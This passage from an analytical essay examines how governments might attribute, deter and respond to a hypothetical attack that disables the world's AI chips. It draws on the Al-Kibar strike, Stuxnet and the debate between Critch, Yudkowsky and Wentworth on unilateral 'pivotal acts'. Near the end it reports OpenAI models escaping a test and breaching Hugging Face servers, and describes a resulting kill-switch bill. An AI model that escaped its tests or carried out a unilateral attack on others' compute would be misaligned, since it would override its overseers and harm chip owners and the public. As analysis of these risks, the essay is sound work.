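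Assad didn't retaliate, although Brookings' *Iran the Lesson of September 6*, written soon after the raid, called some kind of Syrian retaliation "all but certain". He used Israel's silence to play down the strike, telling the BBC on 1 October that Israeli planes had hit an "unused military building". He said Syria reserved the right to respond, but Hersh, in *What Did Israel Bomb in Syria*, describes his comments as muted. The officials involved gave interviews when Israel finally admitted the strike. Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, concludes from these that the silence was meant to let Assad deny having a nuclear programme and refrain from a military response.

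This is good evidence of what Israel intended, but much weaker evidence that the silence worked. Assad named Israel within a month, and unnamed officials had already told American and European reporters that the target was a reactor. Israel's silence therefore can't have prevented retaliation by hiding who did it, and at most it spared Assad a public Israeli boast.

The zone of denial also shrank considerably in April 2008, when the CIA released a video and a detailed briefing on the reactor. Syria still didn't retaliate, though after seven months the danger may have passed anyway. But Assad had reasons for restraint besides Israel's silence. His army was weaker than Israel's, he had kept the border quiet for years, and a war would have drawn attention to a reactor that Syria had illegally hidden from international inspectors.

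When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it immediately defended the raid in a letter to the UN Security Council, which condemned Israel unanimously. The council held no debate after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* notes that foreign governments stayed quiet even after the CIA's briefing. Israel's silence may have helped, but Chachko points out that the reactors also differed, since Iraq had declared its reactor and built it with French help, whereas Syria had hidden its own and worked with North Korea. Iraq didn't strike back in 1981 either, even though Israel had claimed the raid, but it was already at war with Iran.

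So silence probably made it easier for Assad to do what he already wanted. Cormac and Aldrich think Israel also wanted to show Iran that it would destroy nuclear sites, which could work only if its denials were implausible. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel sends Middle East a message with Syrian airstrike* reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny the target, but that the head of Israeli military intelligence announced that deterrence had "been restored".

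### The silence over Stuxnet

The United States and Israel have kept a similar silence about Stuxnet, although officials talked to reporters. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, also played down the damage, saying in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. He had less to hide than Assad, since inspectors already knew about Natanz, but admitting to serious losses and doing nothing would have made him look weak.

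Iran didn't go to war over Stuxnet, but it may have retaliated covertly. Davis and colleagues' review of major cyberattacks includes two from 2012 that American officials linked to Iran. One flooded the websites of more than 46 American financial institutions with traffic, and the other wiped or destroyed 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iran was also under heavy new sanctions that year, so it isn't clear how much Stuxnet motivated either attack. If they were partly revenge, the official silence kept the conflict limited but didn't prevent retaliation against the United States and its allies.

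### Whether silence would work after a worldwide outage

Assad could call the reactor an unused building because almost nobody had seen inside it. No government could make a similar claim about the loss of its country's AI hardware, because everyone would notice and the owners of the chips would have to tell their shareholders. Insurers would have a reason to publicise evidence against a state, because many policies exclude acts of war.

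Another difference is the number of victims. Carson argues that a government is more likely to keep a rival's secret if others who know it keep it too. In 2007 only a few governments had to stay quiet. With more victims, one angry government could end the pretence by naming the attacker. Suppose 20 governments had identified the attacker and each had a 90% chance of not saying so. If they decided independently, the chance that all 20 would stay quiet would be about 12%. Even at 99% each, it would be 82%. Governments do influence one another, so the real figure could be higher.

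Some victims might prefer not to respond. A country that was far behind in AI would lose some useful services, but it would no longer have to fear that a rival was about to pull far ahead. Many governments would also fear a war with the attacker, and Carson's theory depends on that fear. But Schuessler's objection applies too, because the leading AI powers might see the loss of their compute as a threat to their survival, and fear of further attacks would add to the pressure to respond.

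Secrecy would also be a less convincing sign of restraint than it was for the Soviet pilots in Korea, who were fighting in one country, or for Israel, which destroyed one building. An attacker who had disabled AI hardware everywhere would already have done about as much damage to AI as possible, so not claiming responsibility would reassure few people.

Even refusing to comment could increase suspicion. Many states say nothing after an ordinary cyberattack, whether or not they are guilty, but most innocent suspects would deny an attack on the world's compute as forcefully as they could. Suppose a guilty developer would refuse to comment 80% of the time and an innocent one only 20%. In the earlier example, leading developer A had a 45% chance of being guilty based on the outage alone. If A then refused to comment, that probability would rise to about 77%. A state that never comments on such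 accusations would reveal less by staying silent, which is one reason to keep to the policy even when innocent. But a guilty developer could lie, and investigators would then learn little from its denial.

### Being sure and convincing others

Denial may be more useful for dividing the victims than for calming them. Davis and colleagues distinguish between concluding who was responsible and persuading others. A government needs only its own conclusion to retaliate alone, but it usually has to persuade others to get joint sanctions or win a UN vote.

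The cases reviewed suggest several reasons why people disbelieve governments' accusations. Officials often withhold their evidence to protect intelligence sources, and they seem to accuse others when it suits them politically. Some make accusations too soon. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for a 2015 attack on the power grid before the energy ministry had set up its commission to investigate. Private firms also have credibility problems, since they compete for customers and some have links to governments. The CIA's investment fund, for example, helped finance the security firm FireEye.

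An AI-driven attack would make that last problem worse, because many of the people best able to judge what the attack required would work for the suspects or their competitors.

In the outage example, the probability that A was guilty rose from 45% to 89% when investigators learned that only A's chips had survived. Suppose one government had learned this from a secret source and an ally didn't believe it. If both needed to be 75% sure before acting against A, only the first would act. A's denial would have helped keep the ally from acting, even though the first government was right not to believe it.

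Capability inference has an advantage here because people can follow much of the reasoning about who was able to carry out an attack without seeing intercepted messages. Davis and colleagues propose an independent international body, without government members, that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its evidence. It could make this kind of argument well, but to narrow the list of suspects it would need to know what the developers' unreleased models could do.

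Public doubt hasn't always protected a state that denied an attack. Russia denied involvement in the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, but more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats within weeks. De Buchet (2025), in *Crisis of Secrecy*, argues that better attribution has significantly strengthened NATO's collective responses, though Russia has adapted by exploiting the ambiguity that remains when others can identify its operations but it won't acknowledge them.

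The victim may also prefer to say nothing. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen the personnel records of 21.5 million people. Officials widely believed that China was responsible, but two years later the government still hadn't formally accused it. Davis and colleagues explain that naming a culprit puts a government under pressure to respond effectively, which is hard even for the most capable states. After a worldwide outage, a government might be sure of the culprit and keep quiet because it had no good response. For a while it could truthfully say that the investigation was continuing, but probably not for years.

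### Why a company can't deny it for long

Israel could stay silent for a decade because nobody had the power to search its defence ministry. A company has no such protection from its host state. In Lin's invented example of an intrusion, American investigators can use a subpoena to make an internet provider identify a customer, and a search warrant to examine her computer. If the computer were abroad, they would have to ask another government for help or break into it themselves.

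An AI developer would be in Karen's position. Its employees could refuse to incriminate themselves, but under American law the company couldn't refuse to hand over its records on that ground. Police could also question its staff, some of whom would probably talk. The company could delete its records in advance, but investigators would notice what was missing.

The host state would then have to decide what to tell everyone else. If it protected the company, the company's secret would become a state secret, and other governments might treat the host as responsible. It could instead say that the company had acted alone and prosecute its leaders. Cormac and Aldrich note that some scholars think deniability has always been partly meant to let senior officials deny personal knowledge and punish "rogue elephants" when an operation comes to light.

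Other governments might want to believe this even if they had doubts, because it would spare them a confrontation with a nuclear power. It is probably the closest equivalent to the zone of denial a worldwide outage would allow. Nobody could deny the damage or the company's part in it, but other governments could leave open whether a government had approved the attack.

Other governments would hardly believe that the attackers had acted without orders unless the host state punished them, so the attackers would gain nothing from going along with that story. If they had been following orders, they would also have good reason to say so, as Kuznietsov's lawyers did in the Nord Stream case when they argued that he must have acted for a state.

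## What the attack would tell rivals about further danger

Governments that had lost their AI hardware would have to judge what the attacker might do next, even if they never agreed on who it was. In Yudkowsky's example, tiny machines find and melt GPUs all over the Earth without harming people or vital infrastructure. One commenter expected the nearest authority to arrest the team behind the attack, and Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that such machines could probably melt other things too. A government planning an arrest would therefore have to consider what else the team could destroy.

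The commenter still doubted that a small host state such as Singapore could protect the team, but another participant answered that Singapore would be a much less attractive target for threats if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. That is plausible only if larger governments believed that the team could still do this and would do it for Singapore. The team might refuse to destroy a navy in Singapore's defense, even though it had been willing to melt GPUs to save humanity.

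### What a rival could infer

A rival would probably first ask how good the attacker's AI was. If no public model could have carried out the attack, the attacker presumably had a better one, unless it had used a supplier's access or a flaw that most chips shared. But a government that didn't yet know how the chips had failed might assume the worst, because underestimating the attacker could be far more dangerous than overestimating it.

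Whether the attacker could hit other targets depends on what flaws it had found. A flaw that exists only in AI chips would be useless against a power station. An AI that could find flaws in hardware from many makers, and get past every owner's defences, would probably be dangerous to almost anything with a computer in it. Yudkowsky's argument assumes a general ability like this.

The attacker might also be the only one left with working compute. If a developer the size of OpenAI kept its chips while everyone else lost theirs, its share of the world's compute would rise from about a twelfth to nearly all. World compute has been doubling every seven months, so if the factories survived and kept to their plans, they would need about seven months to replace what the attack had destroyed. The attacker would have no competition during that time, a much longer lead than the leading developers have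 recently had over one another, and could use its AI to extend that lead.

Rivals would still have some computing power in the meantime. One participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and recalled research in which a large group of them had competed with the GPUs of the time, but wasn't sure which paper it was. An attacker that also disabled its own chips would have no lead over its rivals, but it would have trouble convincing anyone that it had no others hidden.

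Everyone would know that such an attack was possible. That could matter even to a government that didn't care who was responsible, because it might want the same ability.

Rivals could act on these fears before identifying the attacker. An innocent developer would therefore face much of the same fear as a guilty one if it couldn't prove that it had no secret model capable of the attack.

### Why states sometimes reveal secret weapons

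Armed forces have long had to decide whether to show a rival something that works best in secret. In *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which can lose their value once an adversary knows about them. Unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy has seen it, a technique that disables missiles through a software flaw may stop working as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw.

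*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), an earlier essay by the same authors, explains the dilemma through the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but doesn't tell anyone in time. A weapon can't deter people who don't know it exists. Announcing it might not be enough, because real governments might be as sceptical as the American general in the film, who dismisses the machine as a trick. A demonstration would convince them, but it might also show them how to defend themselves.

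Green and Long think the choice depends mainly on whether the owner has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could adapt. A state should be most willing to reveal an ability that is one of several and that the rival would need years to counter. For example, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications during the incident. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

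A state should be least willing to reveal a unique ability that a rival could easily counter. According to East German intelligence sources, an American programme of the early 1980s called CANOPY WING was meant to interfere with Soviet command systems. The United States didn't hint at it, because the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

In the 1960s, the United States kept its ability to track Soviet missile submarines secret. In an *International Security* interview, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that the United States had no comparable source of warning that the Soviets were preparing for a major war, and it expected them to catch up quickly if they found out. A spy ring led by John Walker, who worked for the US Navy, then gave the secret away. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range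 and kept the submarines that carried them closer to home, where Soviet forces could protect them.

By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to track the submarines, and its admirals talked about this much more openly in Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quiet submarines, whatever they learned. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial strength too high to climb.

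Long also distinguishes between war, crisis and peace. In a war for survival, a state uses whatever abilities it has. Revealing an ability during a crisis may end the crisis, but the rival can then repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later, unless the state has secured a lasting gain. Long thinks revealing an ability is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds over many years.

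James Holmes of the US Naval War College argues in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a state can show what a weapon does and still hide how it works. Green and Long's earlier essay gives stealth aircraft as a probable example. The United States let the Soviets learn that the technology worked, while allegedly feeding them false information about the details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had developed a system to counter stealth aircraft.

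### A method spent or an ability kept

Disabling the world's AI chips would demonstrate the attacker's ability to do so. The demonstration would be hard to doubt, but if the attack left only dead chips, it might not reveal the method. That would strengthen the attacker's bargaining position and leave the victims unsure whether the attacker could do it again.

Rivals can't settle this with Green and Long's theory. An attacker with one unique method that was easy to counter would hide it until it mattered most, then use it. An attacker with a more general ability might also stay quiet until then, especially if it expected its government to seize its AI. Either might believe it was in what Long calls a war for survival if it thought a rival was about to build an AI that would kill everyone. The decision to attack is therefore poor evidence of what capabilities the attacker has left.

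Rivals would learn more from the failures themselves. If engineers traced every dead chip to one shared flaw, they could remove it from the replacements, and the attacker might have no further threat to make. Separate weaknesses in many designs would suggest that the attacker had a system that could find new ones. A participant in the 2021 discussion predicted that chip designers would study what the attacker's machines were looking for and then design AI chips that the machines didn't recognise. The reply was that an attacker with such machines could make further moves to stay ahead. The two were in effect disagreeing about whether the attacker had a single method or a general ability.

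An attack method that can't be used again makes retaliation more likely, because the victims have little left to fear. It also gains the attacker very little time. Long's warning about crises applies here, since disabling the chips is only a temporary gain. Without a lasting agreement, the chips' owners would repair the weakness and start again, perhaps within a year.

If the ability is reusable, retaliation becomes much riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving in to the attacker's demands would do a country 20 units of harm, while a second attack, perhaps on its power grid, would do 100. Assume that the attacker will punish any country that retaliates, if it still can, and ignore the other effects of retaliation. A country that thinks there is a 10% chance that the attacker can strike again expects 10 units of harm from retaliating, so it retaliates. At 30%, it expects 30 units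 and gives in instead. An attacker that had used up its only method would therefore have a strong reason to bluff, because it could prevent retaliation by convincing the country that the chance was above 20%.

Submission is less attractive if the attacker might strike again anyway. Suppose the country is now certain that the attacker can strike again, and thinks there is a 60% chance that it will even if the country gives in. The expected loss from giving in is 20 + 60 = 80. The alternative is a surprise raid to destroy the attacker's remaining computers. If the raid had a 30% chance of success and failure always brought a second attack, the expected loss would be 70, so the country should choose the raid even though it would probably fail.

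Doubt about who was responsible would protect the attacker from such a raid. If the country were only 45% sure that the attacker was leading developer A, as investigators were straight after the outage in the earlier example, the raid's chance of success would fall to 13.5% and its expected loss would rise to 86.5, which is worse than giving in. The country would have to be more than two thirds sure for the raid to be the better choice. Those investigators reached 89% after they learned that only A's chips had survived, which would be enough. This calculation omits the harm to A if it were innocent, so a responsible government would want to be surer than that threshold requires.

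A commenter on Critch's 2022 post wrote that states don't generally negotiate with terrorists, so a developer that threatened them would have to convince them it could carry out the threat, and would need to be safe from a pre-emptive strike while it did so. The commenter thought the developer might face a missile or police with a search warrant, depending on where it was and what it had threatened.

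Other rivals might race to get the same ability. They would have little compute at first, but they would have strong reason to divert the first replacement chips from hospitals, banks and cloud customers to a military AI programme. An attack meant to stop dangerous AI development could therefore lead governments to resume it with less caution. The commenter on Critch's post who expected governments to rebuild the chip factories also predicted a more combative world that would encourage an AI race.

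### Why nobody would believe a promise to stop

In the invented example, reducing the chance of an unprovoked second attack from 60% to 40% would cut the expected loss from giving in from 80 to 60, and the raid would no longer be worthwhile. The attacker therefore has a strong interest in reassuring its victims, and they have a strong interest in being able to believe it. But an attacker would make the same promises whether or not it planned to strike again.

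Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer that the attacker leave everyone alone and nobody retaliate, but nothing would force the attacker to keep to this once its victims had relaxed. Even if its leaders were sincere, somebody else might later replace them or steal their AI. Their host state might also seize the AI, as the 2021 commenter expected.

Giving up the ability to attack again would persuade rivals more than a promise not to use it. However, a developer can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy of an AI model. Inspectors checking that the attack would no longer work might need to know how it had been done, which would give their governments a good start on repeating it.

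The attack could contain some evidence that the attacker's aims were limited. If the attacker had gone to great trouble to keep hospitals running, or had lost all its own chips, victims would find it harder to believe that it wanted to rule the world. They would weigh that against its secret preparations to destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of other people's property.

An attacker that was still hiding would also struggle to prove that a promise to stop at AI chips was genuine, because anyone could send one anonymously. It would have to include details that only the attacker could know, and these would help investigators find it. A threat of a second attack would need the same proof. But an attacker that wanted only to stop AI development might not need to make a threat, because the owners of replacement chips could guess that the new chips would be disabled too.

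Victims would find the attacker's threats easier to believe than its reassurances. Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's formula that deterrence is the product of capability, will, and the opponent's belief in both. A successful attack would be strong evidence of capability and will, whereas victims would be reassured only if they believed that an attacker with the capability had lost the will to use it.

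Fear could also lead rivals to prepare for the wrong attack. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal a capability so that competitors spend money countering something they only partly understand. An attacker could benefit in this way without planning to, if governments spent the following year hardening chips against a method the attacker would never use again.

### Proof that it can be done

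Before an attack, informed people could reasonably doubt, as the players in the tabletop exercises did, that sabotage could do more than slow AI development. Afterwards they would know it could, which might help anyone hoping to repeat the attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), calls this kind of danger an "idea hazard", meaning that a general idea can create a risk even without detailed instructions. He adds that just showing something is possible, such as building a nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will succeed in copying it.

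The Soviet nuclear programme supports this less than its speed suggests, because Soviet scientists knew before the United States destroyed Hiroshima that a bomb might be feasible. In 1941, spies in Britain supplied a secret report that concluded it was. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, which he took as a sign of secret work. A small Soviet programme was running by 1943. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and almost four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely.

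Spies had also supplied much of the design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working on the American bomb at Los Alamos, described the plutonium version in detail to a Soviet courier in June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested it. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Hiroshima mainly raised the priority of the Soviet bomb programme. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of a special committee with enormous powers over labour and materials. Beria had worried that some of the intelligence was disinformation, and a ruined city was much better evidence that the bomb worked. That August the American government also published an official history of its project, the Smyth Report, which Soviet scientists studied closely. Since the Soviet Union received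 the proof, the stolen design and the Smyth Report within about three months, we can't tell from its success how much the proof alone helped.

German physicists provide a cleaner test because they had worked on nuclear energy during the war without stolen American plans. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. On the evening of the Hiroshima bombing, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, and his early estimates of the uranium needed were far too high. About a week later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a much lower and roughly correct figure. News reports had given them a few hints by then, but knowing that the Americans had succeeded seems to have prompted Heisenberg to redo his calculations. He still had only a theory of the bomb and no factory to make the uranium.

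Proof that someone had disabled the world's AI chips would probably help governments that were already working on such an ability, because sceptical leaders would take their experts more seriously and give them more money. It would be less help to a government without experts or suitable AI, just as the bombing of Hiroshima didn't enable most countries to build a bomb.

The physics behind nuclear weapons does not change, but chip makers might repair whatever the attacker had exploited. Rivals would therefore know that the attack had once been possible, but not that it still was. Their own defenders would also learn from it, perhaps faster than imitators, because every chip maker in the world would be looking for the cause.

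### Fear without an attack

Critch argues that rivals who learned that a developer intended to carry out an attack would become afraid long before it happened. In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, he says the intention turns AI development into a winner-takes-all contest, in which desperate competitors take more risks and pay less attention to safety. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), adds that other companies would fear that the developer might destroy the world by mistake, and would try to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own. The developer's own chief executive might also worry that employees willing to attack other companies for the greater good might one day attack their employer for the same reason.

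John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the problems with planning to act alone without comparing them with the alternative, in which the major governments agree on an effective joint act. Wentworth considered that far less likely. Critch answered that a unilateral act can't come out of nowhere, so the fear and panic beforehand are part of its consequences. Wentworth saw the argument but still thought that aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how others would react.

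Wentworth's objection is about whether the plan is worth the fear it causes, and he doesn't deny that it causes fear. His claim about orders of magnitude is a judgement with no calculation behind it. If Critch is right about how rivals respond to an intention alone, they would respond much more strongly to a successful attack and suspect every other capable developer of planning one.

Critch prefers a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each carry out part of the change, because it would cause less alarm. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the internet much more secure and can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused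 to take part. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how scary such things are.

The two critics also disagree with Critch about what a frightening demonstration can achieve. In his first post, Critch suggests that a company could show surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to regulate AI, so nobody would need to attack anything. Wentworth's counterexample is gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. The world hadn't banned it despite many alarming results and many proposed rules. Another commenter thought the response to AI could be different, because a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government would threaten states themselves.

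#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Hugging Face breach gave American politicians a real but much smaller demonstration of the danger. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their systems. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited the breach as evidence that the danger was "no longer theoretical" and said the bill addressed the problems the breach had caused.

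But the breach didn't prompt the bill. The draft on Lieu's website, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach and eight days before OpenAI's admission. The text doesn't mention either company. As with the Soviet bomb programme, the demonstration added urgency to work already under way.

The bill might not cover the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test when they escaped. The sponsors could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. The breach might also fall outside the bill because the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and an unreleased model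 did most of the damage.

So far the breach is weak evidence for Critch's hope that demonstrations lead to regulation. Lieu said in August that further hacks by AI agents made the bill more urgent, but the bill was still in committee in late November. He hoped Congress would pass it before the session ended.

If it became law, the bill would help the American government investigate an attack on the world's compute in some circumstances. A company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve its model and records of what the model had done, and officials could inspect its premises. However, the bill is mostly about AI that acts against its developer's wishes. Its clause on large economic losses covers only conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, so it might not cover a company that ordered the attack, though that company would have broken many other laws. Foreign governments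 would also have to rely on what American officials chose to tell them, because under the bill, freedom of information laws would not apply to the non-public information that companies submit.
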